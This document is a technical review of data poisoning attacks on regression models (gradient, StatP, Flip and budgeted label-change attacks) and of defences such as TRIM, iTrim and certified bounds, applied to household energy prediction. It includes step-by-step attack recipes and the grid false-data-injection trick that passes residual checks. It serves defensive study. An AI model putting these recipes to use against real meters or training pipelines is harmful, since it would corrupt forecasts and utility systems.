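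### Working from substitute data

Computing the gradient requires the true training data, which a black-box attacker lacks. Jagielski and colleagues assume that such an attacker still knows the features and the learning algorithm. The attacker collects a substitute dataset, fits a model to it, runs the whole attack against this model, and adds the resulting points to the real training set.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) also describes the reverse case, in which the attacker knows the training data but not the algorithm, and develops the attack on a different kind of model. An attacker who lacks the training data for a home energy model might substitute a public appliance dataset or readings from their own house.

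### A cheaper statistical attack

Jagielski and colleagues looked at which way the gradients push a false point. The response moves further from the original regression line at each step. The features also move away from the line, and keep going in the direction in which the line has already shifted. Points therefore tend to end up near the corners of the allowed range, which suggested placing them there from the start. The resulting attack, StatP, has four steps:

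1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the training data. (The covariance measures how the features vary together.)
2. Draw random points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Round every feature to 0 or 1.
4. Ask the trained model for its prediction at each point, and set the response to whichever of 0 and 1 is further away.

For example, a sampled point with features 0.7 and 0.2 becomes (1, 0). If the model predicts 0.3 there, the attacker sets the response to 1. In an appliance model, such a point might combine the highest recorded kitchen temperature with the lowest humidity and the highest energy use. StatP needs no gradients or repeated refitting, and it does not depend on the target's regression algorithm.

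StatP needs to query the trained model. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) consider this unrealistic in many cases. They also found that StatP fails against nonlinear models. True data rarely lie in the corners of the feature space, so a flexible model can fit the false points there without changing its predictions elsewhere.

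Their own attack, Flip, requires only substitute data and the range of plausible responses. It takes the points whose responses are closest to either end of the range, keeps their features, and moves each response to the opposite end. The false points then have very different responses from true points with similar features. In the three-point example, Flip would choose (3,3) and turn it into (3,0), the worst possible point, without using the model.

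Müller and colleagues tried Flip on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose is hard to get right. They added 2% false data, about what one of the dataset's 59 contributors supplies on average. The average error rose from 8.49 to 10.99 for a ridge regression and from 10.05 to 12.33 for a neural network.

### Results on health, loan and housing data

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on models that predict warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, using a public dataset for each. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, split equally into training, validation and test sets. They varied the poisoning rate from 4% to 20% and averaged the results over five runs. For comparison, they adapted an older attack on classifiers, which uses inverse flipping, adjusts only the features and measures the error on the clean training data.

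In the most damaging case, the mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. The effect varied a lot with the data and with the details of the attack, as these results for LASSO at a poisoning rate of 20% show:

| Starting response | Attack adjusts | Clean data for the outer level | MSE, housing | MSE, loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse flip (older attack) | Features | Training | 0.054 | 0.027 |
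| Boundary flip | Features | Training | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| Inverse flip | Features and response | Training | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| Boundary flip | Features and response | Training | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| Inverse flip | Features and response | Validation | 0.369 | not reported |
| Boundary flip | Features and response | Validation | not reported | 0.038 |

An MSE of 0.369 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6, or 60% of the range of house prices, which makes the model useless. The attack reached the same MSE at a poisoning rate of 12%, so the extra false points did not increase the error. On the loan data, the best attack produced an error only about 40% higher than the older attack did. Jagielski and colleagues observe that a linear model fits the loan data poorly even without an attack. They suggest that false points do more damage when the true data lie close to a line,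 because the attacker can then place them further from the true data. If this is right, a linear model that fits a household dataset badly may be harder to damage by a large factor, but its predictions would be poor even without an attack.

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack on LASSO changed the predicted warfarin dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. For someone on 30 mg a week, a change of 139% is about 42 mg a week. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the change was at least 75% for half of the patients.

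StatP was usually somewhat less damaging than the best gradient attack, but it did about as well against ridge regression on the health and loan data, and 11% better against LASSO on the loan data. It was also much faster. On the housing data, it took about a tenth of a second, while the gradient attack took 337 seconds against ridge and 408 against LASSO.

The attacks usually lost little effect when the attackers had no access to the training data. With substitute data, StatP caused between 0.89 and 1.11 times the error it caused with the real training set. The gradient attack did more damage with substitute data in five of the six cases, causing between 1.03 and 1.78 times the error. This can happen because the gradient attack finds only a local maximum, even with full knowledge, and starting from a different dataset can lead it to a higher one. In the sixth case, ridge regression on housing,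 the attack lost more than half its effect.

The substitute records were of the same kind as the target's. Energy records from two homes may differ more than two samples of house sales do, so an attack developed on one home's records could work less well against another's.

### When the inner model is a neural network

Many load forecasters and disaggregation models are neural networks, for which the optimality condition used in the derivation no longer identifies the model that training will produce. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and its slope is zero at many points other than the best fit. Training also often stops before the slope reaches zero.

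Even where the condition holds, solving the linear system takes too much computation for large models. According to Müller and colleagues, the time to solve it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A regression with 30 parameters needs roughly 27,000 operations, but a network with a million parameters needs about $10^{18}$. The attacker also has to solve a new system at every step.

Muñoz-González and colleagues got round this in 2017 by differentiating the training procedure. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, makes a series of small updates, each of which depends on the previous one and on the data. An attacker can therefore trace the effect of a false point through the updates by applying the chain rule to each in turn. Storing every intermediate set of parameters would take too much memory, so their method, back-gradient optimisation, runs the updates in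 reverse and recalculates the parameters along the way.

The three-point example shows that a few updates can be enough. Training starts at $w = 1$ with a false point at (1,0), and each update subtracts 0.05 times the slope of half the sum of squared errors. The derivative of $w$ with respect to $x$ is −0.100 after one update, −0.120 after two and −0.124 after three, which matches the exact answer to three decimal places.

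Training a real network takes many thousands of updates, and following all of them requires too much computation. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, calls direct optimisation intractable for deep networks for this reason, and notes that attackers approximate the gradient from a few updates. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, the 2017 attack was limited to a single-layer network, and a later method called MetaPoison extended the approach to realistic networks. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) still describes calculating how the weights respond to a false point as the hard part, and cites evidence that some approximations of this response are inaccurate for neural networks.

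Most of this work concerns classifiers, whereas load forecasting is a regression task. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, is the first to study optimised attacks that aim to make deep regression networks less accurate overall. Their attacker, too, has to account for the model being retrained whenever the false points change.

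### Changing real readings within a budget

All the attacks so far add invented points, which is difficult where each meter supplies a fixed number of readings. Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, consider an attacker who instead changes the responses of real points. The number of points stays the same, and the features stay as they were. This is much closer to altering meter readings. If $\delta_i$ is the change to response $i$, the attacker solves

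$$\max_{\sum_i\delta_i^2\,\le\, c}\; W(D',\theta^\star)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta^\star\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;L\big(\{(x_i,\,y_i+\delta_i)\},\,\theta\big)$$

where the budget $c$ limits the sum of the squared changes. Squaring makes a single large change expensive compared with many small ones.

In the three-point example with a budget of 1, the best attack lowers the responses from 1, 2 and 3 to about 0.73, 1.47 and 2.20. The weight falls to 0.73 and the error on the true points rises to 0.33. Spending the whole budget on the third point would raise the error only to 0.21. The altered points also lie exactly on a straight line, so every residual is zero. In ordinary least squares, any part of a change that does not follow a linear pattern in the features has no effect on the weights, so an attacker with a limited budget has no reason to include it. A defence such as TRIM, which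 looks for large residuals, would not detect the attack.

Solla and Royset attacked an elastic net, a regression that combines the ridge and LASSO penalties. The LASSO penalty has no derivative at zero, so they solved a slightly smoothed version of the inner problem and gradually reduced the smoothing. Their data were synthetic, with 50 features and between 50 and 250 training points. Their attacker knew and could change all the training data.

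With 100 training points, the error on the validation data about doubled, from 8.48 to between 16 and 17. A random search through 2,000 possible attacks raised it to only 11.3. The error on data the attacker had not used also rose, to about 13. The fastest version took 2.9 seconds on a laptop.

Solla and Royset set the budget at about 1% to 5% of the squared size of the responses, which allows larger changes than the percentages suggest. A 3% budget allows changes of about 17% of the responses' size before squaring, so readings of around 300 Wh could each move by about 50 Wh. The formulation doesn't require the changes to sum to zero, so a utility's sum check might catch them, unless the attacker altered a copy of the data after the check or added that requirement as another constraint.

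### How much worse could an attack be?

A gradient attack shows that some damage is possible, but a better attack might do more. To find an upper limit, a researcher has to solve the bilevel problem globally, which means proving that no other choice of false points would do more damage. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) attempt this for logistic regression in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. Logistic regression estimates the probability that a case belongs to one of two classes, such as "theft" and "honest". In their setup, the attacker adds points with labels fixed in advance, half in each class, and chooses their features.

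They too replace training with its optimality condition. In logistic regression this contains the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns a score $t$ into a probability, and it also multiplies unknown features by quantities that depend on the unknown weights. Both make the problem nonconvex. To remove the sigmoid, Costa and colleagues introduce a new variable $\alpha$ for each point and use the inequality

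$$\log(1+e^{t})+\alpha\log\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)-\alpha t\;\ge\;0$$

The left side is zero only when $\alpha$ equals the sigmoid of $t$. At $t = 0$, where the sigmoid is 0.5, the left side is zero for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.19 for $\alpha = 0.8$. Costa and colleagues require the sum of the left sides over all points to be no more than zero. None of them can be negative, so each must be zero and every $\alpha$ must equal the sigmoid of its $t$. This single requirement is convex once they substitute in the optimality condition.

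Treating each product of $\alpha$ and a false point's features as one unknown then makes the optimality condition linear. The only remaining nonconvex terms are products of two variables, which global solvers can handle by splitting the variables' ranges into smaller and smaller pieces.

The researchers tested the method on eight datasets, including breast cancer diagnosis, banknotes and spam, but none on energy. The training sets had about 60 to 1,400 points, with up to 58 features. The number of false points was 5% to 20% of the number of true ones, which is a poisoning rate of 4.8% to 16.7%.

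Ordinary local attacks took under a second on average for every dataset except spam, and cut accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. The global problem of finding the worst possible attack was far harder. For breast cancer at the lowest poisoning rate, the best attack found raised the model's loss on the clean training data to 45.6. The standard formulation gave an upper bound of 149 on the loss any attack could cause, and the new one reduced this to 73.8. Across all the datasets, the new upper bounds were between 4% and 78% above the best attack found, compared with between 4% and 227% for the standard formulation. But none of the 128 runs, each limited to one hour, proved that an attack was the worst possible. The public appliance dataset is more than ten times the size of the largest training set tested.

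## Trimmed regression as a defence

A utility that cannot keep false points out of its training set can try to fit a model that ignores them. Deleting outliers before training can miss some false points, because they need not be outliers. For example, the false point (3,0) could be added to the three true points from the last section, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). Both of its values lie within the allowed range, so a check on each value separately would pass it, even though the combination is wrong. Jagielski and colleagues make a similar point about their StatP attack, which draws its false points from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the true data.

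Measuring each point's distance from the fitted line works better, but false points pull the line towards themselves. One false point at (3,0) lowers the weight from 1 to 0.609 but still has the largest residual, 1.83, against 1.17 for the true point (3,3). Two false points at (3,0) lower the weight to 0.44. The true point (3,3) then has the largest residual, 1.69, against 1.31 for each false point, so deleting the worst-fitting point would remove a true one.

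### How TRIM works

Jagielski and colleagues propose TRIM, a defence that alternates between fitting the model and choosing which points to fit. The defender has to supply the number of false points, $p$, which also determines the number of true ones, $n$.

1. Pick $n$ points at random and fit the regression to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every point in the training set, including those left out of the fit.
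3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the regression to these points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss on the kept points stops changing.

Unlike a one-off filter, TRIM can readmit a point it left out earlier. It closely resembles least trimmed squares, a method from 1984 that minimises the sum of the $h$ smallest squared residuals. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) gives 75% of the points as a typical choice of $h$, which lets the fit withstand up to 25% outliers. TRIM applies the same idea to penalised regressions, such as ridge and LASSO, and to outliers that an attacker has chosen.

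In the example, TRIM keeps three of the four points. If the first fit uses all four, the weight is 0.609. The false point has the largest residual, so TRIM drops it. Refitting on the other three returns the weight to 1, and further rounds don't change it.

But TRIM starts from a random subset, which might be (1,1), (2,2) and (3,0). The weight is then 5/14, or 0.357. The true point (3,3) has a residual of 1.93, and the other residuals are at most 1.29, so TRIM keeps the same three points and stops. The mean squared error on the true points is 1.93, compared with 0.715 without a defence.

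The other three starting subsets lead to the right answer. A defender can therefore run TRIM from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest loss. In this example, the loss is 0 for the true points and 1.07 for the bad subset. With thousands of points, a few restarts make a bad result less likely but cannot rule it out.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first of two theorems that Jagielski and colleagues prove is that TRIM terminates in a finite number of iterations. Neither choosing the smallest residuals nor refitting can raise the loss, so each iteration either lowers it or ends the process. The loss cannot keep falling forever because there are finitely many possible subsets. There can be a huge number of them, but TRIM took a few dozen iterations at most in their experiments.

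The second theorem concerns the quality of the fit. Let $a = p/n$, with $a<1$. Let $\theta^\star$ be the model fitted to the true data $D_{tr}$ alone, and let $\hat\theta$ be the model with the lowest loss over every possible choice of $n$ points from the poisoned set. Then there is a subset $D'$ of $(1-a)n$ true points for which

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\left(1+\frac{a}{1-a}\right)L(D_{tr},\theta^\star)$$

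The proof starts with the $n$ true points, which are one of the possible choices, so the best choice has a loss no higher than theirs. At most $p$ of the chosen points are false, so at least $n-p=(1-a)n$ are true. The squared residuals of these true points sum to no more than those of all the chosen points. Dividing by $(1-a)n$ instead of $n$ gives the factor $1/(1-a)$, which equals the bracket. This factor is 1.25 when $a$ is 20%. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the highest that Jagielski and colleagues tested, $a$ is 25% and the factor is 1.33.

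The theorem applies to the global optimum, which TRIM may not reach. In the example, a line fits the true points perfectly, so the bound is zero, but from the bad start TRIM ends with a line that misses every true point. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that TRIM finds a local minimum and that no efficient algorithm guarantees the global one.

The bound also leaves out a share $a$ of the true points, and these can be the ones that matter. Suppose a model predicts a home's overnight consumption from a single input, whether an electric car is charging. The true data cover ten nights: eight without the car, at 1 kWh each, and two with it, at 7 and 9 kWh. An attacker adds two false nights on which the car supposedly charged and the home used 1 kWh. TRIM must keep ten of the twelve nights:

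| Nights kept | Loss on kept nights | Prediction with car | Error on the ten true nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve (no defence) | 4.25 | 4.5 kWh | 2.65 |
| The ten true nights | 0.2 | 8 kWh | 0.2 |
| Eight nights without the car and two false ones | 0 | 1 kWh | 10 |

The last choice has the lowest loss, so it is the global optimum. The theorem holds, because the model fits eight of the ten true nights perfectly. But the model predicts that charging a car uses no electricity, and its error is almost four times as large as with no defence. Jagielski and colleagues extend the guarantee from part of the true data to all of it by assuming that any large enough subset is representative, and that assumption fails here.

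The trimmed objective can itself favour the wrong line. *On the super-efficiency and robustness of the least squares of depth-trimmed regression* (2025) gives a seven-point example in which the five smallest squared residuals sum to 8.5 for a flat line and 11.1 for the correct sloping one, so the objective favours the flat line. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) notes that if a fixed share of the points is contaminated, no method can recover the true weights exactly, however large the dataset. The unavoidable error grows with both the share of contaminated points and the noise in the true ones.

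Other results bound the error in the weights, but only under assumptions about the data. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) describes a 2025 bound for least trimmed squares that allows false inputs as well as false responses, provided the defender first filters the inputs. The bound assumes that the inputs are not too prone to extreme values. In every direction, their average fourth power must be at most a constant times the square of their average second power. The constant must be at least 3 for a normal distribution centred on zero, and at least 50 (0.02/0.02²) for an input that is 1 on 2% of nights and 0 otherwise, so the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. According to *RobustLDS* (2026), another 2025 analysis, of trimmed and Huber regression, assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances,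 but the temperatures of neighbouring rooms are correlated.

### Comparison with older defences

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on their warfarin, loan and house-price data against their strongest gradient attacks. They compared it with three main alternatives:

- Huber regression makes the penalty for a large residual grow in proportion to its size rather than its square.
- RANSAC fits a model to a random sample and counts the points that lie far from it. If there are too many, it tries another sample.
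- RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", comes from spam filtering. It trains the model with and without each point, and rejects points that make the predictions much worse.

With ridge regression, the attack raised the error on house prices to 60 times that of the unpoisoned model. Huber regression could raise the error further, to 3.3 times that of the undefended ridge model. RONI increased the error by 18%. It works poorly because each false point does little damage alone, even when many together do a lot. RANSAC reduced the error, but only to 4.7 times that of the unpoisoned model.

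TRIM's error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in every case except LASSO on house prices, where it was 6.4% lower, perhaps because TRIM also removed some unusual but real sales. TRIM was the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on the house-price data, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC and 15.7 for RONI.

These results are impressive, but the test favoured TRIM in two ways. The defender knew the exact number of false points, and the attacker had optimised them against an undefended model. Jagielski and colleagues describe their false points as similar to the true data, but many lie at the edge of the allowed range. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observe that defences which reject extreme values can detect such attacks.

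### When the defender has to guess

A real defender does not know how many false points there are, or whether there are any. Müller and colleagues tested the effect of guessing wrong by poisoning the same three datasets with their Flip attack and running TRIM with six guesses at the number of false points. They measure false points as a percentage of true points, so the 4% they added is a poisoning rate of 3.8%. The error on clean test data was lowest when the guess was also 4%. Lower guesses left false points in the training set, while higher ones removed true points and the information they carried.

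Müller and colleagues use the training loss to choose TRIM's guess at the share of false points. The usual method, trying several values to see which best predicts data held back from training, doesn't work here because the held-back data may contain false points too. On the warfarin data, the training loss fell steeply as the guess rose to 4% and then barely changed, because TRIM had already removed the points with very large errors.

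Their remedy, iTrim, uses this kink to estimate the poisoning rate. It runs TRIM with increasing guesses at the rate and picks the first whose training loss differs from the previous one by less than a threshold, set at 0.001. As written, this rule picks the guess just after the kink, so it tends to remove slightly too much data. It also can't pick the first guess, zero, because there is no earlier loss to compare it with, so it always removes some data. In their main test, iTrim tried six guesses from 0 to 14%, and the lowest above zero was 2.8%. It would therefore discard at least 2.7% of the data even with no attack.

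That test covered 26 datasets, seven kinds of regression and up to 10% of false points. To imitate a cautious defender, Müller and colleagues had ordinary TRIM assume that 14% of the points were false. Both defences worked, but iTrim did better in almost every case, especially when the real share was far below 14%. This shows that an adaptive guess works better than a large overestimate, but not that it would beat a good fixed guess. The researchers also chose iTrim's threshold using the same 26 datasets, although they found that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well.

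The test included three nonlinear methods: neural networks, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression. TRIM can work with any of them, because it only needs to refit the model and rank the residuals. The warfarin results, with 2% of false points added, show the average error in the predicted dose:

| Model | Clean data | Poisoned | Poisoned, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
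| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

iTrim undid nearly all of the damage, including to the nonlinear models. Huber regression hardly needed the help, which seems to contradict its poor showing against Jagielski and colleagues' attacks. The likely explanation is that Flip is a cruder attack and that 2% is a small dose.

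The second theorem gives less assurance for neural networks. Its proof also covers nonlinear models, but it assumes the best possible fit to the chosen points, which training a neural network does not guarantee. A flexible network can also fit some false points so closely that their residuals are too small for TRIM to exclude them.

### Attackers who stay close to the line

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed an attack that balances damage against the risk of detection. In their formula, the risk is lowest for false points whose distance from the clean regression line is about one standard deviation of the residuals, where many true points also lie. Each such point does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. The researchers consider this realistic for sensor networks, where many devices share the same weakness and compromising another takes little extra effort.

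Researchers tested the attack on four datasets, including the UCI appliance data. TRIM and similar defences generally did well at low poisoning rates and badly at high ones. When the attack was weighted mostly towards avoiding detection, most defences left the model with a larger error than no defence would have. This may be partly because the researchers set the defences to reject 40% of the points at every poisoning rate, which discards many genuine points when the rate is low.

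The researchers removed that handicap in their synthetic example by giving TRIM the exact number of false points, but it still began to fail at a poisoning rate of around 24%. They believe the false points had by then moved the line so far that true points had the larger residuals. The same thing happens in the small example with two false points at (3,0), a poisoning rate of 40%. If TRIM starts from the fit to all five points and keeps three, it discards (3,3), then (2,2), and ends with a weight of 0.05.

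The researchers propose an alternative, BayesClean, which doesn't need the poisoning rate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of uncertainty for each prediction, and rejects points outside that range. False points that disagree with the true ones widen the range, which makes BayesClean more lenient. It outperformed most defences when more than 20% to 30% of the points were false. But in the experiments, it rejected points only half a standard deviation from the prediction, a limit that many true points also exceed.

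### Rare but true events in household data

TRIM removes the readings that the model fits worst, and in household data these are often genuine. Suppose a utility trains a forecaster on a year of unpoisoned daily readings and guesses a poisoning rate of 10%. TRIM will discard 36 or 37 days of genuine data. If heating demand rises faster in severe cold than a straight line predicts, the days of a cold spell will have some of the largest residuals, and TRIM may discard them all. The forecaster will then underestimate demand in the next cold spell, when an accurate forecast matters most.

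Even iTrim's minimum of 2.7% amounts to ten days a year, enough to remove a whole cold spell. Its method of choosing a guess could also lead it to treat a new electric car as an attack. If a household buys one in December, the last month of the training year, the charging days make up 8.5% of the data and stand out from all the earlier days. Removing them would make the training loss fall steeply, just as removing false points does.

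An attacker could exploit this by adding false points that contradict the true records of a rare event, as in the ten-night example, so that TRIM removes the true records. Such an event often has few true records, so the attacker would need few false points to outnumber them.

Adding outdoor temperature and car charging as inputs makes a model's residuals smaller on genuine days, so TRIM is less likely to remove those days. This is not sufficient, since the model in the ten-night example already included car charging. Training on many homes helps more, because a cold spell then affects every home and other households also own cars. Listing the rows that TRIM removes is also useful. If they all fall in one freezing week, someone should check the weather records before accepting the trimmed model.

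TRIM therefore suits household data best when false points are few and far from the regression line, and when the true data contain many examples of each kind of day. The results on drug doses and house prices are encouraging, but those experiments shuffled the records at random. A household model has to predict next winter from the last one, and its training data may include only one cold spell.

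### Certified bounds

Another approach is to calculate a certificate, which is a bound on the harm that any attack within a stated limit could do. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) obtains certificates by median voting, with no assumptions about the distribution of the data. In a simple version, the defender splits the data into 101 parts, trains a model on each and takes the median of their predictions. A false point affects only one part, so 50 false points can corrupt at most 50 models, and the median stays within the range of the other 51 predictions. For the UCI appliance data, this would leave about 195 records per model, and 50 false points would be only 0.25% of the total.

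*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows how to certify an ordinary neural network against poisoning without changing how it trains, as long as the attacker can make only limited changes to the data. At each training step, the method calculates, for every weight, an interval containing all the values an attacker could produce. The certificate covers small changes to many readings, which TRIM can miss.

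The intervals are wider than necessary. For example, suppose an attacker can change the response of each of the three true points by up to 0.1. Training starts at a weight of 0, and each step subtracts 0.05 times the slope of half the sum of squared errors. After two steps, the attacker can reach weights from 0.871 to 0.949, but the method gives an interval from 0.829 to 0.991 because it calculates the worst case for the weight and for the update separately. The excess builds up with each step, and after ten steps the interval is about 17 wide, although the weights an attacker can reach span less than 0.1.

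Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on a UCI dataset of household power consumption, using a small network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. In one setting, the attacker could alter 100 records in each batch of 10,000, moving each input by up to 0.01. The bound on the network's error was looser with a stronger attacker or a larger network, and tighter with larger batches. Useful bounds often require larger batches or less training than usual, which may make the model less accurate.

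*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) solves for the worst attack exactly, which removes the slack left by approximate methods. So far this works only for small linear models, and it takes far more computation than those methods.

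## A two-stage attack on appliance energy prediction

Most of the experiments described so far used data on drug doses, loans and house prices. Billah and colleagues tried similar methods on a household energy model, and describe their 2021 paper as one of the earliest on attacking and defending such models. Their "bi-level" attack has a transit stage, in which the attacker alters sensor readings on their way from the house to the server, and a training stage, in which the attacker adds false points to the training set on the server. Only the training stage is bilevel in the mathematical sense, because it uses the optimisation method of Jagielski and colleagues.

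### The house and its sensors

The data are the UCI appliance records, which come from a single house in Stambruges, Belgium. *A Survey of AI-Powered Mini-Grid Solutions for a Sustainable Future* (2024) describes the house as new and designed to need no more than 15 kWh of heating and cooling per square metre a year. Two adults and two teenagers usually live there, and one of the adults regularly works from home.

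The way the house collected its data limits what an attacker could alter in transit. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, wireless sensors sent temperature and humidity readings about every 3.3 minutes, and the dataset contains ten-minute averages, so each average combines about three readings. To raise an average by 3 °C, an attacker could add 3 °C to all three readings or 9 °C to one of them. Separate meters logged the energy use, and the weather data came from a public website. Someone who controlled only the wireless sensors could therefore change the temperature and humidity inputs, but not the appliance energy use that the model learns to predict.

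Billah and colleagues describe a different system, in which each appliance's energy data travel over the wireless network, but the dataset records only the appliances' combined energy use. When the researchers test their defence against the transit stage, they assume the attacker can reach only the temperature sensors, out of 28 sensors and other data sources.

They attack three regressions: OLS, ridge and LASSO. They divide the data into training, validation and test sets, but do not give the sizes.

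### What the attacker has to know

For the transit stage, the attacker must know how the smart home system is configured and be able to change some sensor readings. Billah and colleagues consider the configuration trivial to obtain because it rarely changes. They accept that physical protection would make the sensors harder to tamper with.

For the training stage, the paper describes the same white-box and black-box attackers as Jagielski and colleagues, but does not specify which one produced its results. It recommends keeping the poisoning rate below 25%, since an attacker normally controls only a small part of the data, although its own tests go up to 25%.

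It is unclear why one attacker would need both stages. Someone who can add points to the training set on the server can probably also change the sensor readings stored there, and so has no need to intercept readings in transit. The transit stage makes more sense for an attacker who can reach the wireless network but not the server, and that attacker cannot carry out the training stage.

### A condition borrowed from the power grid

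In the transit stage, the true readings $s$ become $s_a = s + i$, where $i$ lists the change to each sensor. The change is zero for every sensor that the attacker cannot reach. Billah and colleagues add another condition:

$$i = Mv$$

Here $M$ is a matrix that relates the sensors' measurements to the observations they send, and $v$ is a vector that the attacker chooses.

The same condition appears in research on power grids, which the paper does not cite. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, studied the software that estimates the condition of a grid from meter readings. It assumes that

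$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ contains the meter readings, $x$ the unknown quantities, such as voltage angles, and $e$ the measurement errors. The matrix $H$ depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are usually more meters than unknowns, so the readings can be checked against one another. The software finds the best estimate $\hat{x}$ and raises an alarm if the readings are too far from what that estimate implies, which means that $\lVert z - H\hat{x}\rVert$ exceeds a threshold.

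As a simplified example, suppose a cable supplies two streets, and three meters measure the flow to each street and the total. The true readings are 3, 5 and 8 MW. If an attacker raises only the first reading, to 6 MW, the street readings no longer add up to the total. The least-squares estimates become 5 and 4 MW, with a total of 9 MW, so all three meters are 1 MW away from their estimates and the alarm may go off. But if the attacker also raises the total to 11 MW, the three readings agree, and the software accepts a flow of 6 MW to the first street.

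In general, an attacker who adds $Hc$ to the readings, for any vector $c$, shifts the estimate by exactly $c$. The two changes cancel out in the check:

$$\lVert (z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c)\rVert = \lVert z - H\hat{x}\rVert$$

In the example, $c$ is (3, 0) and $Hc$ is (3, 0, 3). The false readings pass whenever the true ones would have passed, however large $c$ is.

Liu, Ning and Reiter's longer 2011 version proves that such an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than $m-n$ meters, where $m$ is the number of meters and $n$ the number of unknowns. With three meters and two unknowns, any two meters are enough. An attacker who controls only the street meters can raise one by 3 MW and lower the other by 3 MW, which leaves the total correct. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, injecting a chosen error into one estimated quantity usually required controlling only 10 meters.

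However, the grid attacker needs to know $H$, which Liu and colleagues regard as a strong requirement. Maintenance and equipment failures frequently change a grid's layout, and normally only the control centre has the current version.

### What the condition achieves in a house

Billah and colleagues use the same construction with different notation, but the system they describe has no consistency check for the false readings to pass. An attacker could just add 5 °C to one thermometer. Meeting the condition therefore gives the attacker no advantage and can exclude useful attacks. In the two-street example, it rules out changing one meter alone, which would work if nobody compared the meters.

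The researchers never specify $M$ for the house. If each sensor reports its own measurement, $M$ is the identity matrix, so $Mv$ equals $v$ and every possible change satisfies the condition. The equation also works only if $p$ and $q$ are equal, because the researchers define $M$ as having $q$ rows and $p$ columns. This gives $Mv$ $q$ entries, while $i$ has $p$, one for each sensor.

A house with a meter on every circuit could have a check of this kind, because the circuit readings should add up to the main meter's, apart from small losses. An attacker who changed one circuit's reading would have to change the main meter's or another circuit's to match. The UCI data contain no whole-house total.

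The temperatures of neighbouring rooms tend to move together. Matrix recovery, the defence proposed for the transit stage, relies on this kind of regularity to separate the readings into a regular pattern and a few scattered errors. If $M$ described the pattern, false readings that satisfied $i = Mv$ would follow it too. Matrix recovery would then have trouble separating them from true readings, so the condition would help the attacker.

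### How accurate a clean model is

Judging the damage requires knowing how well the models work without an attack. Candanedo and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, compared four kinds of model, including linear regression. The best was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, but it explained only 57% of the variance in the test data, according to *Monash University, UEA, UCR Time Series Extrinsic Regression Archive* (2020).

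Linear regression does much worse. Assadian and Assadian (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Appliance Energy Usage*, fitted six kinds of model to the same variables, plus others derived from the date and time. Results for three of the models are below. The typical error is the square root of the MSE, and the variance explained is 0% for a model that always predicts the mean and 100% for a perfect one.

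| Model | Typical error | Variance explained | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 91.5 Wh | 20% | 58.9% |
| Gradient boosting | 64.8 Wh | 60% | 31.5% |
| Extra trees (another method based on decision trees) | 59.6 Wh | 66% | 25.4% |

These figures imply that a model that always predicted the mean would have a typical error of about 102 Wh, so linear regression reduces the error by only about a tenth. This is unsurprising, because room temperatures and the weather are poor predictors of when someone will start the oven.

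The poor fit also limits the damage from crude tampering with the thermometers. Suppose an attacker adds random errors that average zero and are unrelated to the true readings or to energy use. With plenty of data, training on these inputs has much the same effect as adding a ridge penalty, because it pushes the weights of the unreliable inputs towards zero. Even if all the weights fell to zero, the model would predict the mean, so its typical error on clean data could rise only from about 92 to 102 Wh. To do more harm, the attacker would have to make the errors follow a pattern, for example by raising the readings whenever the appliances used a lot of energy.

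### The reported damage

Billah and colleagues report the attack's effect mainly as MSE, apparently on data rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the MSE was 0.07 for OLS and 0.04 for ridge. An MSE of 0.07 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26, or 26% of the range. At 10%, LASSO's MSE was 0.07, and the attack affected OLS the most and ridge the least.

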